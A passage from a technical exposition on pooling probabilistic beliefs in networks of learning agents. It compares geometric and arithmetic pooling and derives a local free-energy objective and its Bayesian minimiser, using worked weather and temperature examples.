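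For several quantities at once, the same formulas hold with matrices in place of the precisions. Koliander and colleagues identify this as covariance intersection, which engineers use to combine estimates from several sensors. The method is cautious because an average of precisions can't exceed the largest of them. Two forecasters who each have a precision of 0.04 produce a pool with a precision of 0.04, whether they used the same data or entirely separate data. With separate data and no prior information, the correct precision would be 0.08.

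### Axioms for the two rules

Instead of choosing a score, one can list properties that a sensible pooling rule should have and find out which rules have them. Molavi and colleagues did this for agents with imperfect recall, who use only their neighbours' current beliefs. They added three conditions:

- Label neutrality: renaming the hypotheses makes no difference to how an agent merges beliefs about them.
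- Monotonicity: if a neighbour's belief in one hypothesis rises and its belief in no other hypothesis does, the agent's merged belief in that hypothesis rises too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone restricts attention to some of the hypotheses, pooling the restricted beliefs gives the same result as pooling the full beliefs and then restricting.

They prove that, with at least three hypotheses, the merged log odds of any two hypotheses must be a weighted sum of the neighbours' log odds, with positive weights. By independence, the merged log odds of storm against calm are some function $h$ of the neighbours' log odds for those two, and label neutrality makes $h$ the same for every pair. The log odds of storm against fog equal those of storm against calm plus those of calm against fog, so $h(x+y) = h(x) + h(y)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted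 sums, and monotonicity makes the weights positive. A further condition, unanimity, requires that an agent whose neighbours all hold the same belief adopts it. This makes the weights sum to 1, and the result is geometric pooling.

To get the arithmetic rule, Molavi and colleagues keep the other conditions but replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with separability, which requires the merged belief in a hypothesis to depend only on the neighbours' beliefs in that same hypothesis. With only two hypotheses, independence and separability both hold automatically, so the axioms do not distinguish between the rules. Matta and colleagues note that the derivation from divergences does not have this limitation.

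An example with three hypotheses shows what each rule gives up.

| | Storm | Calm | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Suppose fog turns out to be impossible. Ana's belief in a storm becomes 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, and pooling these with equal weights gives 0.5 under both rules. If they instead pool first and then exclude fog, the geometric rule still gives 0.5, but the arithmetic rule gives 0.13/0.50 = 0.26. The arithmetic result therefore depends on the order of the two steps.

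Now suppose the agents only care about storms and treat calm and fog as a single hypothesis, "no storm". Ana's belief in a storm is 0.08 and Ben's is 0.18. The arithmetic pool is 0.13, as before, but the geometric pool drops from 0.22 to 0.12. The probability of a storm under geometric pooling therefore depends on how finely the agents divide the alternatives. Geometric pooling can even change a probability that everyone agrees on. In an example from Baccelli and Stewart, two agents both give a hypothesis a probability of 0.25 but disagree about the other two hypotheses, and the geometric pool gives it 0.26.

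No useful pooling rule avoids both problems. Koliander and colleagues prove that, for continuous quantities, a rule must copy one agent's belief if it is to give the same result whether agents pool before or after merging hypotheses, and whether they pool before or after updating on shared evidence.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore needs a separate defence. In 2015, Molavi and colleagues argued that Bayesian agents satisfy it in a wide range of cases, so that geometric pooling departs from Bayesian rationality only through imperfect recall, while DeGroot's rule also departs from it by violating independence. Their published paper gives a more limited result, which assumes that the structure of the network and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, and that any agent whose information can reach Ana by two routes with no intermediary in common is also her direct neighbour.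 The three forecasters in a line meet this last condition, but four agents in a ring who each listen to both sides do not, because news from the opposite agent arrives by two routes. Without restrictions on the network or the kind of data, Bayesian learning can take a much more complicated form.

### Shared and private evidence

Philosophers and statisticians also test whether a pooling rule gives the same result when people update before pooling as when they pool before updating. Suppose Ana (0.5) and Ben (0.9) both see falling pressure on the same public barometer, which multiplies the odds on a storm by 0.8/0.3. Under geometric pooling, both orders give odds of 8, or a probability of 0.89. Under arithmetic pooling, updating first gives 0.84 and pooling first gives 0.86. A chairperson could therefore influence an averaged forecast by choosing whether to poll the experts before or after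 the news.

Geometric pooling passes this test because updating multiplies every belief by $\ell$, so the pool gains a factor of $\ell$ raised to the sum of the weights, which is 1. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Koliander and colleagues also report the converse, that a rule must be geometric pooling if it has this property and its value at each hypothesis depends, up to normalisation, only on the beliefs in that hypothesis.

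But agents in a network mostly see different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 0.5 probability of a storm and see falling pressure on separate barometers. Each now gives a storm a probability of 0.73, and both pooling rules return 0.73. A Bayesian with both readings would give it 0.88. Geometric pooling raises each private likelihood to the power of that agent's weight, so with equal weights each reading counts as half a reading. Multiplicative pooling counts both readings in full by multiplying the beliefs with weights of 1 each, then dividing out the shared prior once so that it doesn't count twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with the distinction between shared information, which supports geometric pooling, and private information, which supports multiplicative pooling.

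In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich (2019) treats the pooled belief as the group's belief and requires it to change by Bayes' rule whenever members learn something. Which pooling rules meet this requirement depends on who learns the information and on whether it rules out some hypotheses or only makes them less likely.

| | All members learn it | One member learns it | Any subgroup may learn it |
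|---|---|---|---|
| News that excludes hypotheses | Geometric, at least one positive weight | Geometric, all weights positive | Geometric, all weights positive |
| News with any likelihood | Geometric, weights sum to 1 | Multiplicative, every weight is 1 | No rule works |

The weights in the top row need not sum to 1. The theorems assume a finite number of hypotheses, at least three, and at least one that nobody has ruled out. They also require that the group be undecided when all its members are completely undecided and, except for the multiplicative rule, that small changes in members' beliefs never make the group's belief jump. The impossibility in the last cell needs neither of these last two conditions. It holds because one neighbouring cell requires each weight to be 1 and the other requires the weights to sum to 1, which cannot both be true in a group of two or more. If members may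 disagree so completely that every hypothesis is ruled out by someone, the only rules left in any of the six cases depend on a single member's belief, and most cases have no rule.

The table doesn't include arithmetic pooling with more than one positive weight. But Dietrich's theorems only partly support geometric pooling in a network, because neither of their two pure cases describes a network that exchanges beliefs repeatedly. Ana's barometer readings are private and change likelihoods without excluding anything, so her case falls under the multiplicative rule. That rule would be correct for a single exchange between agents with independent data. Once beliefs circulate, each already contains some of the others, and full weights would lead to double counting. Weights that sum to 1 avoid the worst of this, but they give new private evidence too little weight.

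Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) raise a different objection in *Jeffrey Pooling*. They consider someone who consults peers one at a time and lets each revised opinion affect her views on other matters. Of the standard rules, only the multiplicative one, which they call "upco", guarantees that the order of consultation makes no difference. Order can matter even for a single question. Suppose Ana starts at 0.5 and gives each new opinion equal weight with her own. Under geometric pooling, she ends at 0.53 if she hears Ben (0.9) and then someone at 0.3, but at 0.71 if she hears them in the reverse order. Arithmetic pooling gives 0.50 and 0.65, and multiplying the odds gives 0.79 either way. The objection has less force in the models considered here because an agent merges all its neighbours' beliefs at once, with weights fixed in advance.

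### When pooling matches a Bayesian's conclusion

The most demanding standard for a pooling rule is to match the belief of a Bayesian who treats the others' announcements as evidence. Earlier work had shown that arithmetic pooling with positive weights can't meet this standard when agents start from a common prior and report their probability for one event, except in the trivial case where they all expect to report the same number. Baccelli and Stewart found that geometric pooling can meet it under strong assumptions. All agents start from the same prior, which gives every state a positive probability. Each then learns a true fact that excludes some states. Everyone knows which facts the others might have learned, and everyone announces their probability for every state. Under these conditions, a pooling rule always gives the Bayesian answer if and only if it is geometric, with non-zero weights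 that sum to 1.

A storm is equally likely to arrive at night, in the morning, in the afternoon or in the evening. Ana learns that it will not come in the evening, so she gives 1/3 to each of the other times. Ben learns that it will come either at night or in the evening, so he gives 1/2 to each. Together they know that it will come at night, and the geometric pool gives night a probability of 1. The arithmetic pool with equal weights gives night 0.42 and leaves some probability on each of the other three times, even though Ana or Ben has ruled each of them out.

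The proof shows that geometric pooling succeeds here because of the veto, which critics usually count as its main defect. If any agent has excluded a state, its veto removes that state from the pool. On the remaining states, every agent's belief is proportional to the common prior, so their weighted product is too. The weights therefore don't affect the result, and Ana could give Ben a weight of 0.01 or 0.99 and reach the same belief.

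This limits how far the theorem applies to noisy evidence. Baccelli and Stewart extend it to some cases without a common prior, but only if the agents agree on the relative probabilities of all the states that nobody has excluded. Ana at 0.5 and Ben at 0.9 have excluded nothing and still disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also assumes complete announcements, and the example with two separate barometers shows why this matters. If a "state" includes both readings as well as the weather, Ana gives probability zero to every state in which her own barometer was steady, and Ben does the same for his. The geometric pool of their beliefs about these full states gives a storm the correct probability of 0.88. When they announce only their beliefs about the weather, as agents in social learning models do, the pool gives 0.73.

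### What a defender of averaging can answer

However, arithmetic pooling fails these tests only if its weights stay fixed. Suppose Ana thinks that either her model or Ben's is right, with probability 0.5 each. In the example with three hypotheses, she had given fog a probability of 0.90, so its exclusion is strong evidence against her model. Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.1 for her and 0.9 for Ben, and the pooled probability becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, the same figure that had seemed inconsistent. The same adjustment reconciles 0.84 and 0.86 in the public barometer example. Averaging is then consistent with Bayes' rule, and the mistake was to keep trusting both forecasters equally after one had predicted better. But to adjust the weights, Ana must know how probable each neighbour considered the evidence, and DeGroot's model doesn't allow the adjustment because its weights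 are fixed.

In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) represents arithmetic pooling as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weight on a person equals that person's "truth-conduciveness". This notion comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large majority of independent voters is very likely to be right if each voter is more often right than wrong. Baccelli and Stewart place Romeijn's work in a tradition that does not fix the entire prior in advance, so their negative result for arithmetic pooling does not refute Romeijn's account.

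A more radical reply is to reject the test. Dietrich calls the conflict with Bayesian updating "a death penalty for the averaging rule", but only for those who accept that beliefs should always change by Bayes' rule. He mentions an alternative called imaging, which moves the probability of an excluded hypothesis to the most similar remaining one, instead of dividing it among all the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. Imaging and averaging give the same result in either order.

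Accuracy over many forecasts is less helpful to the defender. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging different well-calibrated forecasts generally gives a forecast that is too spread out. In the example with separate barometers, a storm follows 88% of the time when both forecasters say 73%, but averaging gives 73%. Geometric pooling with weights that sum to 1 also gives 73%, so this case does not favour it over averaging.

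Averaging has the practical advantage of needing less information. To find the arithmetic pool for a storm, Ana needs only one number from each neighbour, and the answer does not depend on how they classify the other possibilities. The geometric pool requires their beliefs about every hypothesis on a common list. Baccelli and Stewart accept that there is a trade-off between needing little information and agreeing with Bayes' rule. A group that wants only the probability of a storm may choose averaging for this reason, but the advantage matters less to agents who need a complete belief as the prior for their next observation.

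## One local objective for evidence and neighbours

Ana can now find a belief by two separate minimisations. In one she fits a new reading without straying far from a prior, and in the other she merges her belief with Ben's. Both scores put the candidate belief first in the KL divergence, so she can add the misfit of the reading to the weighted divergences from her neighbours' beliefs and minimise the total:

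$$F_i(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)] + \sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q\|q_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s latest observation, and the $q_j$ are the current beliefs of the agent and its neighbours. This objective replaces the ordinary free energy's single divergence from a prior with a weighted average of divergences. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2016) stated the objective and proved which belief minimises it in *Distributed Learning with Infinitely Many Hypotheses*, and Nedić and colleagues built their longer 2017 paper on it. Others had already analysed versions of the resulting update rule for finite lists of hypotheses, so the objective gave a reason for a rule that was known to work.

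### The minimiser

Most of the proof is already in hand. The weighted divergences are equal to $D(q\|g_i) - \log Z_i$, where $g_i$ is the geometric pool of the neighbours' beliefs and $Z_i$ is the sum that normalises it. Substituting this gives

$$F_i(q) = \underbrace{D(q\|g_i) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)]}_{\text{free energy with prior } g_i} - \log Z_i.$$

The first two terms are complexity minus accuracy, which is the ordinary variational free energy with the pooled belief as the prior. The last term does not depend on $q$. The minimiser is therefore the Bayesian posterior for that prior:

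$$q_i^{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{g_i(\theta)\,\ell_i(x_i|\theta)}{m_i(x_i)} \;\propto\; \ell_i(x_i|\theta)\prod_j q_j(\theta)^{w_{ij}},$$

where $m_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the pooled belief gave to the observation before it arrived. Writing the free energy in its third form shows that the minimiser is unique:

$$F_i(q) = D(q\|q_i^{\text{new}}) - \log m_i(x_i) - \log Z_i.$$

Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe derive the same expression by working backwards from the solution, adding and subtracting the divergence relative to it. Their proof also covers continuous parameters, with integrals in place of sums.

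Ana is again at 0.5 and Ben at 0.9, with equal weights. Their pooled odds are 3, and a falling reading on Ana's barometer raises them to 8, a probability of 0.89. The table compares this belief with three others.

| Ana's belief in a storm | Misfit | Half the divergence from her old belief | Half the divergence from Ben's | $F_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
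| 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Without Ben, she would have stopped at 0.73. The lowest value she can reach is 0.50, of which 0.39 is the surprise of the reading under the pooled belief and 0.11 is the disagreement between her and Ben. She can't reduce either part by choosing a different belief.

If an agent gives itself a weight of 1, the objective becomes its own free energy and the rule becomes Bayes' rule. If its observation is uninformative, the rule becomes geometric pooling. Neighbours affect the update only through the prior, and once Ana has that prior, she treats her reading exactly as she would alone.

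This holds only if the weights sum to 1. If they summed to 2, the divergences would count double and the reading would enter as $\ell_i^{1/2}$, which is the same as halving the step size $\gamma$ in mirror descent. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe fix $\gamma$ at 1.

### Why averaging does not fit

Arithmetic pooling also minimises a weighted sum of divergences, with the arguments the other way round, so one might try adding the misfit to that sum instead. Let $a_i$ be the arithmetic pool. Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant $c$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives

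$$q(\theta) = \frac{a_i(\theta)}{c - \log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)}.$$

This update differs from Bayes' rule even for an agent with no neighbours. A falling reading would move Ana's belief from 0.5 to 0.70, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.73. An agent can average its neighbours' beliefs and then apply Bayes' rule, but the two steps minimise divergences in opposite directions. This is a better argument for geometric pooling than the fact that it minimises something.

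Averaging can also fit the combined objective if the weights are allowed to vary. Oukaci and colleagues prove that one can write any differentiable pooling rule that meets their conditions as a geometric rule whose weights change over time. If Ana is at 0.5 and Ben is at 0.9, averaging gives 0.70, the same as geometric pooling with a weight of 0.39 on Ben. The equivalent weight is 0.23 when Ben is at 0.99 and 0.16 when he is at 0.999. An averaging agent therefore does minimise the combined objective in each round, but the objective does not account for the weights, which depend on the beliefs the agent is merging and shift away from Ben as he becomes more certain.

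### A Gaussian example

With Gaussian beliefs, the whole round takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose Ana and Ben are estimating the air temperature at an offshore buoy. Ana's belief has mean 0 °C and precision 1, Ben's has mean 4 °C and precision 3, and Ana again weights them equally. The pooled precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the pooled mean is (0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 × 4)/2 = 3 °C.

Ana then receives a reading of 5 °C from the buoy, with noise of precision 2. For Gaussians, Bayes' rule adds the precisions and averages the means, weighted by precision. Her new belief has precision 2 + 2 = 4 and mean (2 × 3 + 2 × 5)/4 = 4 °C.

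She can check this by minimising the objective directly. For a candidate with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ it is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12\big[2(\mu-5)^2 + 0.5\,\mu^2 + 1.5\,(\mu-4)^2\big] + \tfrac12(2 + 0.5 + 1.5)\,s^2 - \tfrac12\log s^2.$$

The three squares come from the reading, Ana's old belief and Ben's belief. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $4\mu - 16$, so the best mean is 4. The sum of the terms in $s^2$ is lowest at $s^2 = 1/4$, a precision of 4. At the minimum, Ben's belief contributes nothing to the derivative with respect to $\mu$ because his mean is also 4, and the contributions from the reading and Ana's old belief cancel.

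In general, if agent $i$'s observations have noise of precision $\kappa_i$, then

$$\lambda_i^{\text{new}} = \kappa_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\lambda_j, \qquad \mu_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\kappa_i x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\lambda_j\mu_j}{\lambda_i^{\text{new}}}.$$

Nedić and colleagues give this filter and similar ones for counts and for unknown variances. Each message consists of two numbers, no matter how much data it is based on.

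### The rule for restricted beliefs

Few models are so convenient. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a neural network, an agent cannot compute the exact posterior, let alone send it to anyone. Lalitha, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Bayesian Learning over Graphs*, therefore restrict the beliefs that agents send to a manageable family $\mathcal{Q}$. Each of their agents holds examples that consist of an input and a label, such as an image and the digit it shows, and $\ell_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the label when it sees the input. Every agent starts with a belief that rules nothing out. A round then has five steps:

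1. The agent draws a batch of examples from its own data.
2. It updates its private belief $q_i$ on the batch by Bayes' rule, which gives $b_i(\theta) \propto \ell_i(\text{batch}|\theta)\,q_i(\theta)$.
3. It projects $b_i$ onto $\mathcal{Q}$, which means finding the member of the family with the lowest divergence $D(q\|b_i)$. Call this member $\hat b_i$.
4. It sends $\hat b_i$ to the agents that listen to it, and receives $\hat b_j$ from each of its own neighbours.
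5. It pools the $\hat b_j$ geometrically, and the result is its private belief for the next round.

Taken literally, step 2 requires the very posterior that nobody can compute. But $D(q\|b_i)$ differs from the free energy of $q$ only by a constant, so steps 2 and 3 together amount to

$$\hat b_i = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ D(q\|q_i) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(\text{batch}|\theta)] \Big\}.$$

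Lalitha and colleagues point out that this is variational inference with the private belief as the prior. The agent computes its approximate posterior directly from its prior, and $b_i$ is needed only in the proof.

The connection with the combined objective appears one round later. The private belief $q_i$ is by then the pool of the beliefs the neighbours sent, so $D(q\|q_i)$ equals $\sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q\|\hat b_j)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the minimisation gives the next message:

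$$\hat b_i^{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(\text{batch}|\theta)] + \sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q\|\hat b_j) \Big\}.$$

From the second round on, the beliefs these agents send one another therefore minimise the combined objective over $\mathcal{Q}$. The local problem is the same in both papers, but the later one solves it over a smaller set of beliefs.

*Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning on Graphs*, a companion paper by Lalitha, Kilinc and colleagues (2019), uses the same rule without the projection, and its regression experiment shows what the pooling step contributes. Two agents have to learn how an output depends on two inputs. The second input is always zero in the first agent's data, and the first input is always zero in the second agent's data, so neither can learn the full relationship alone. Their beliefs are Gaussian, which makes every step exact. Working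 alone, both agents predicted new cases worse than a central learner with data on both inputs, but with the rule their errors fell to the central learner's level. This can happen with fixed weights because pooling also weights each belief by its precision. An agent whose data contain nothing about a parameter has a low precision for it, so the pooled mean comes mostly from the agent that does have data.

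### Pooling first or updating first

An agent pools before updating in the rule of Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, but updates before pooling in the five steps above. Researchers have not settled on either order. Oukaci and colleagues (October 2026) describe pooling first as the standard formulation, while *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (2025) has agents discount their old beliefs, update on the new observation, and then combine the results.

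Over many rounds, update-first and pool-first agents alternate between the same two operations, and they differ only in when we read off their belief. Suppose beliefs are unrestricted and everyone starts with the same one, so that an initial round of pooling would change nothing. Then the beliefs that update-first agents *send* are exactly the beliefs that pool-first agents *hold* in every round.

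Within a single round, however, the choice can change a decision. In a network of just Ana (0.5) and Ben (0.9), for example, each gives the other a weight of one half. Ana's barometer shows falling pressure and Ben's shows steady pressure, which multiplies his odds by 0.2/0.7.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief in a storm | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Ben's belief in a storm | 0.46 | 0.72 |

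If they pool first, each counts their own latest reading in full and does not yet know the other's. If they update first, each counts both readings at half weight. Pooling 0.89 and 0.46 gives 0.72, so the right-hand column shows the beliefs in the left-hand column half a round later. The belief held just after updating is better for an agent that must act at once on its own instrument, and the pooled belief is better for agents that must act in unison.

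The same thing happens in the temperature example if Ana updates before pooling and Ben has no reading. Her belief moves to mean 3.33 and precision 3, and pooling with Ben gives mean 3.67 and precision 3. The reading now adds 1 to the precision instead of 2.

Updating first has an objective of its own. Kayaalp, Bordignon and Sayed (2022), in *Social Opinion Formation and Decision Making Under Communication Trends*, write it as

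$$\sum_j w_{ij}\Big\{ D(q\|q_j) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_j(x_j|\theta)] \Big\}.$$

Each term in braces is neighbour $j$'s own free energy, evaluated at agent $i$'s candidate belief. Ana would therefore choose the belief with the lowest average free energy across her neighbourhood. She can do this without Ben's reading or his likelihood, because his free energy is the divergence of $q$ from his updated belief, plus a constant, so she needs only that updated belief. *BayGo* (AlShammari, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2020) derives the same update with Lagrange multipliers, from an objective with an explicit step size that is then set to 1.

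The two objectives have the same divergence term but differ in the misfit, which covers the agent's own observation in one and a weighted average over the neighbourhood in the other. If all the agents see the same data and have the same likelihood, the average equals the single term, and the order of updating and pooling makes no difference. This is external Bayesianity again, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana trace to Madansky in 1964 in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. The theorems connecting it with geometric pooling are proved in Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* and in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* by Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986). Ana and Ben have separate barometers, so the columns of the table differ.

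### Projecting before or after pooling

Agents whose beliefs are restricted to $\mathcal{Q}$ project their posteriors onto it before pooling, because the restriction is meant to keep messages short. This could go wrong if the pooled belief falls outside $\mathcal{Q}$, or if it lies in $\mathcal{Q}$ but differs from the belief the agents would have reached by pooling their exact posteriors and then projecting the result.

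Exponential families rule out the first problem. These are families, among them the Gaussian, beta and gamma distributions, whose members have the form

$$q(\theta) = h(\theta)\exp\big(\eta\cdot T(\theta) - A(\eta)\big),$$

where $h$ and $T$ are the same for every member, $A(\eta)$ takes care of normalisation, and the numbers $\eta$ are the natural parameters. The log of such a belief is linear in $\eta$ apart from the normalising term. A weighted average of log beliefs therefore gives another member of the family, with natural parameters $\sum_j w_{ij}\,\eta_j$. For a Gaussian, $\eta$ consists of the precision times the mean and, up to a constant factor, the precision. In the temperature example Ana has (0, 1) and Ben has (12, 3), which average to (6, 2). The buoy's reading adds (10, 2), and the result, (16, 4), is a Gaussian with mean 4 and precision 4.

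Nedić and colleagues prove that, in conjugate models, an agent's update in each round always averages its neighbours' natural parameters and adds a contribution from its own observation. The updated belief is already in $\mathcal{Q}$, so the projection changes nothing and the agents can apply it at any point.

For other families, the pooled belief can fall outside $\mathcal{Q}$. Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains mixtures of two Gaussians, for forecasters who expect either a mild night or a cold one. A geometric pool of two such beliefs with equal weights multiplies the square roots of their densities, and the normalised result is generally not a mixture of two Gaussians. The agent must then either keep a more complicated private belief or project onto $\mathcal{Q}$ a second time.

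Even in an exponential family, projecting first can change the answer if the exact posteriors lie outside $\mathcal{Q}$. Let $\theta$ have two components, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the Gaussians that treat them as independent. Ana's exact posterior has means (0, 0) and Ben's has means (3, 0). Their precision matrices are

$$\Lambda_{\text{Ana}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{Ben}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

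so Ana believes the components have a correlation of −0.5, and Ben believes it is +0.5. If they project first, each keeps their means and the diagonal of the matrix, and the pool with equal weights has means (1.5, 0). If they pool the exact posteriors, the off-diagonal entries cancel. The result is already in $\mathcal{Q}$, with the same precisions as before, but its means are (1.5, −0.75).

The exact pool is the better summary of what they believe. Ana thinks the second component is probably 0.75 lower if the first is 1.5 higher than she expected, and Ben thinks the same if the first is 1.5 lower than he expected. They therefore agree about the second component when the first is at 1.5, but they lost that agreement when they dropped the correlations from their messages.

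This also limits the interpretation of the update-first objective. Minimising the neighbourhood's average free energy over $\mathcal{Q}$ would mean pooling the exact posteriors and then projecting. The agents of Lalitha and colleagues do something slightly different. Their messages minimise the combined objective over $\mathcal{Q}$ in every round, but errors from one round's projection enter the next round's prior. Their convergence proof does not address this issue because it assumes that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every belief over a finite set of hypotheses.

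### What the objective takes as given

The combined objective determines a belief once the weights and the neighbours' beliefs are known, but it can't sensibly determine the weights as well. For a fixed candidate $q$, the objective is a weighted average of divergences, which is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest divergence. An agent that minimised over both beliefs and weights would therefore adopt whichever belief, its own or a neighbour's, gave the highest probability to its latest observation. Ana's belief gave falling pressure a probability of 0.55 and Ben's gave it 0.75, so she would adopt his belief entirely and update it to 0.96. If the pressure had been steady, she would have ignored his belief and updated her own.

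AlShammari and colleagues choose the weights in the opposite way. Their agents alternate between minimising over beliefs with the weights fixed and maximising divergence over the weights, so beliefs and weights follow different objectives. Each agent keeps a small fixed weight on itself and gives the rest to the neighbour whose updated belief differs most from its own. The reasoning is that a neighbour with a very different belief has probably seen different data, while one who agrees has little to add. That seems reasonable if everyone is competent and honest, but a forecaster with a broken barometer will also hold a very different belief and may receive most of the weight.

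The objective also assumes that agents share their probability for every hypothesis. People rarely do this, and Kayaalp and colleagues study agents who discuss only one hypothesis per round, as users of a social network discuss a trending topic. If today's topic is fog, Ana hears only Ben's probability for fog and fills in the rest of his belief with her own. Kayaalp and colleagues therefore change the objective so that the divergence from Ben compares Ana's candidate belief with his belief on fog and with her own old belief on everything else. Such agents can still learn the truth, even if they never discuss the true hypothesis, provided that every false hypothesis keeps coming up.

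### The local and the network-wide objective

The combined objective is common to the agents only in its form. Each agent minimises its own $F_i$, which changes every round as the agent receives a new observation and its neighbours' beliefs change, so the agents do not all reduce a single quantity over time. Values of $F_i$ from different rounds are also not comparable, because a rise can simply mean that the reading was unusual. The lowest value Ana could reach was 0.50 after a falling reading, but it would have been 1.24 after a steady one, even though she would have updated just as well.

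Some methods do minimise one fixed free energy for a whole network. In *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025), the target is

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}_k(\theta)] + D(q\|\pi),$$

with one loss for each participant's dataset and a single prior $\pi$. If the losses are negative log likelihoods and $\mathcal{Q}$ is unrestricted, the minimiser is the centralised posterior. Participants approach the solution with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large optimisation into local ones and adjusts them until the local answers agree. *Distributed Variational Bayesian Algorithms Over Sensor Networks* (2020) applies ADMM to sensors that exchange natural parameters with one another. In the federated version, the natural parameters of the solution are a *sum* of local contributions, so every dataset counts in full, whereas geometric pooling takes an average.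 These methods also return to the same data many times, while an agent in social learning uses an observation once and throws it away.

In the social learning problem of Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, what stays fixed is the group's total misfit, $\sum_i D(f_i\|\ell_i(\cdot|\theta))$. It is a function of the hypothesis, not of anyone's belief, and it contains no prior and no neighbours, so it isn't a free energy. Mirror descent connects it with the $F_i$. A central learner could take the same kind of step as a lone one, of size 1 from its previous belief $q_{t-1}$, but with everyone's latest observations in the misfit:

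$$q_t = \arg\min_q \Big\{ -\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)] + D(q\|q_{t-1}) \Big\}.$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to everyone's observations at once. No single agent can take this step, because each has only its own observation and there is no shared previous belief to start from. Instead, each agent keeps its own term of the sum and replaces the divergence from $q_{t-1}$ with the weighted divergences from its neighbours' beliefs. The resulting objective is $F_i$, and the method is distributed stochastic mirror descent. The other agents' observations are missing from this round's misfit, but they reach the agent in later rounds through the beliefs it pools.

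An example from the 2017 paper shows how much the local and network-wide objectives can differ. Four agents form a ring, and each gives itself a weight of 2/3 and each of its two neighbours 1/6. Each agent sees a stream of zeros and ones and models it as tosses of a coin that shows 1 with unknown probability $\theta$. The true frequencies of ones are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total misfit is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$, where it is 0.43. Alone, the first agent would settle on $\theta = 0.2$, where its own misfit is zero but the total is 1.32. The number 0.5 does not appear in any $F_i$ that this agent minimises.

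It gets there through the bookkeeping. If the agents start with the same beta distribution, each belief stays a beta distribution with two parameters, which act as running counts of ones and zeros:

$$\alpha_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\alpha_j + x_i, \qquad \beta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\beta_j + 1 - x_i.$$

Averaging moves the counts around the ring without changing their total, because the weights each agent receives also sum to 1. On average, the four agents together see two ones and two zeros per round, so both totals grow at the same rate. Pooling keeps each agent's counts close to a quarter of the totals, so every belief ends up near 0.5.

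Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe assume such weights throughout, with every row and every column of the table summing to 1. The three forecasters' table doesn't meet this condition, because Ben receives a total weight of 1.5 and Ana and Chloe receive 0.75 each. With those weights, the network would move towards the minimum of a different sum, in which each agent's misfit counts in proportion to its eigenvector centrality $v_i$. Ben's misfit would count twice as much as Ana's.

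The forecasters could fix this by telling their neighbours how many neighbours they have. Under one scheme in the 2017 paper, two agents who listen to each other give each other's views a weight of $1/(2\max\{d_i+1,\,d_j+1\})$, where $d_i$ is the number of other agents that $i$ listens to, and each agent puts the remaining weight on their own view. Ana and Ben would give each other 1/6, as would Ben and Chloe, leaving Ben with 2/3 on his own view and the other two with 5/6 on theirs.

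Lalitha and colleagues do not need this condition because they assume that at least one hypothesis is the best available for each agent individually. Such a hypothesis minimises the weighted sum of misfits for any positive weights, so influence affects only how quickly the agents find it.

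## What the agents come to believe, and how fast

Influence within a network can affect which hypothesis the agents settle on, or only how quickly they settle on it. Geometric pooling and Bayes' rule are both sums on the log scale, so both effects follow from one calculation.

### How evidence travels through the network

Let $\theta^*$ be the hypothesis the network ought to find and $\theta$ one of its rivals. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the log of $q_i(\theta^*)/q_i(\theta)$ after round $t$, and $z_{i,t}$ for the log of $\ell_i(x_{i,t}|\theta^*)/\ell_i(x_{i,t}|\theta)$, which is the evidence in agent $i$'s latest observation. The normalising constants cancel in the ratio, so the combined update becomes

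$$r_{i,t} = z_{i,t} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{j,t-1}.$$

Each agent averages its neighbours' log ratios and adds its own new evidence. If everyone starts out undecided, applying this step $n$ times gives

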